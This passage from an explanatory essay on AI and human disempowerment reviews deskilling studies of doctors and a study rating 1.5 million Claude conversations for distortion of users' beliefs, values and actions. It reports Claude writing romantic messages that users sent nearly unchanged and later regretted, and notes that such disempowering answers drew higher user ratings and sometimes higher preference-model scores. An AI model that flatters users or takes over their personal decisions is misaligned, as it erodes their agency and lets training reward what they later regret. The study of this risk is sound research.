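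The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and the Polish figures are compatible with a fall of less than two points. The studies also measured different growths, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A small loss of skill remains possible, but the evidence for a large one is weak. Both studies cover a single visual task over a fairly short time, so they provide little evidence about what happens to a profession after a decade.

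People can lose a skill without losing agency. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation device. In their view, a lost skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. A doctor who must decide whether the software is right, for example, still needs to be able to recognise an adenoma.

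### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues studied the effect of AI on people's beliefs and choices directly. They used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for three risks:

- reality distortion, in which the conversation could give the user false beliefs
- value judgement distortion, in which the user leaves moral judgements to the AI
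- action distortion, in which the user leaves it to the AI to make or carry out decisions that depend on her values.

Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe risk, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. At a rate of one in 1,000, ten million conversations a day would include 10,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

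In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied complete messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. The users appeared to send them almost unchanged. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In terms of proxy agency, these users had chosen their proxy and could withdraw at any moment, but they had stopped checking whether its messages represented them.

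The study mostly measures potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user later believed or did. It examines single conversations from one company's product, and two of its four authors work for that company. The other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The rates are hard to interpret without a comparison to other influences, since friends, horoscopes and newspapers also distort people's beliefs. The study also does not measure collective agency, which the argument for gradual disempowerment largely depends on.

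Among conversations that users submitted with feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have started trusting AI with more personal matters.

Users also rated these conversations higher than average. Companies often train models partly on such ratings, so training could reward the behaviour that users later regret. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores answers during training and was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Users may have given high ratings because they briefly enjoyed being flattered, or because many of them want someone else to decide. In the second case, a model that returned every decision to its users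 would also override their choice.
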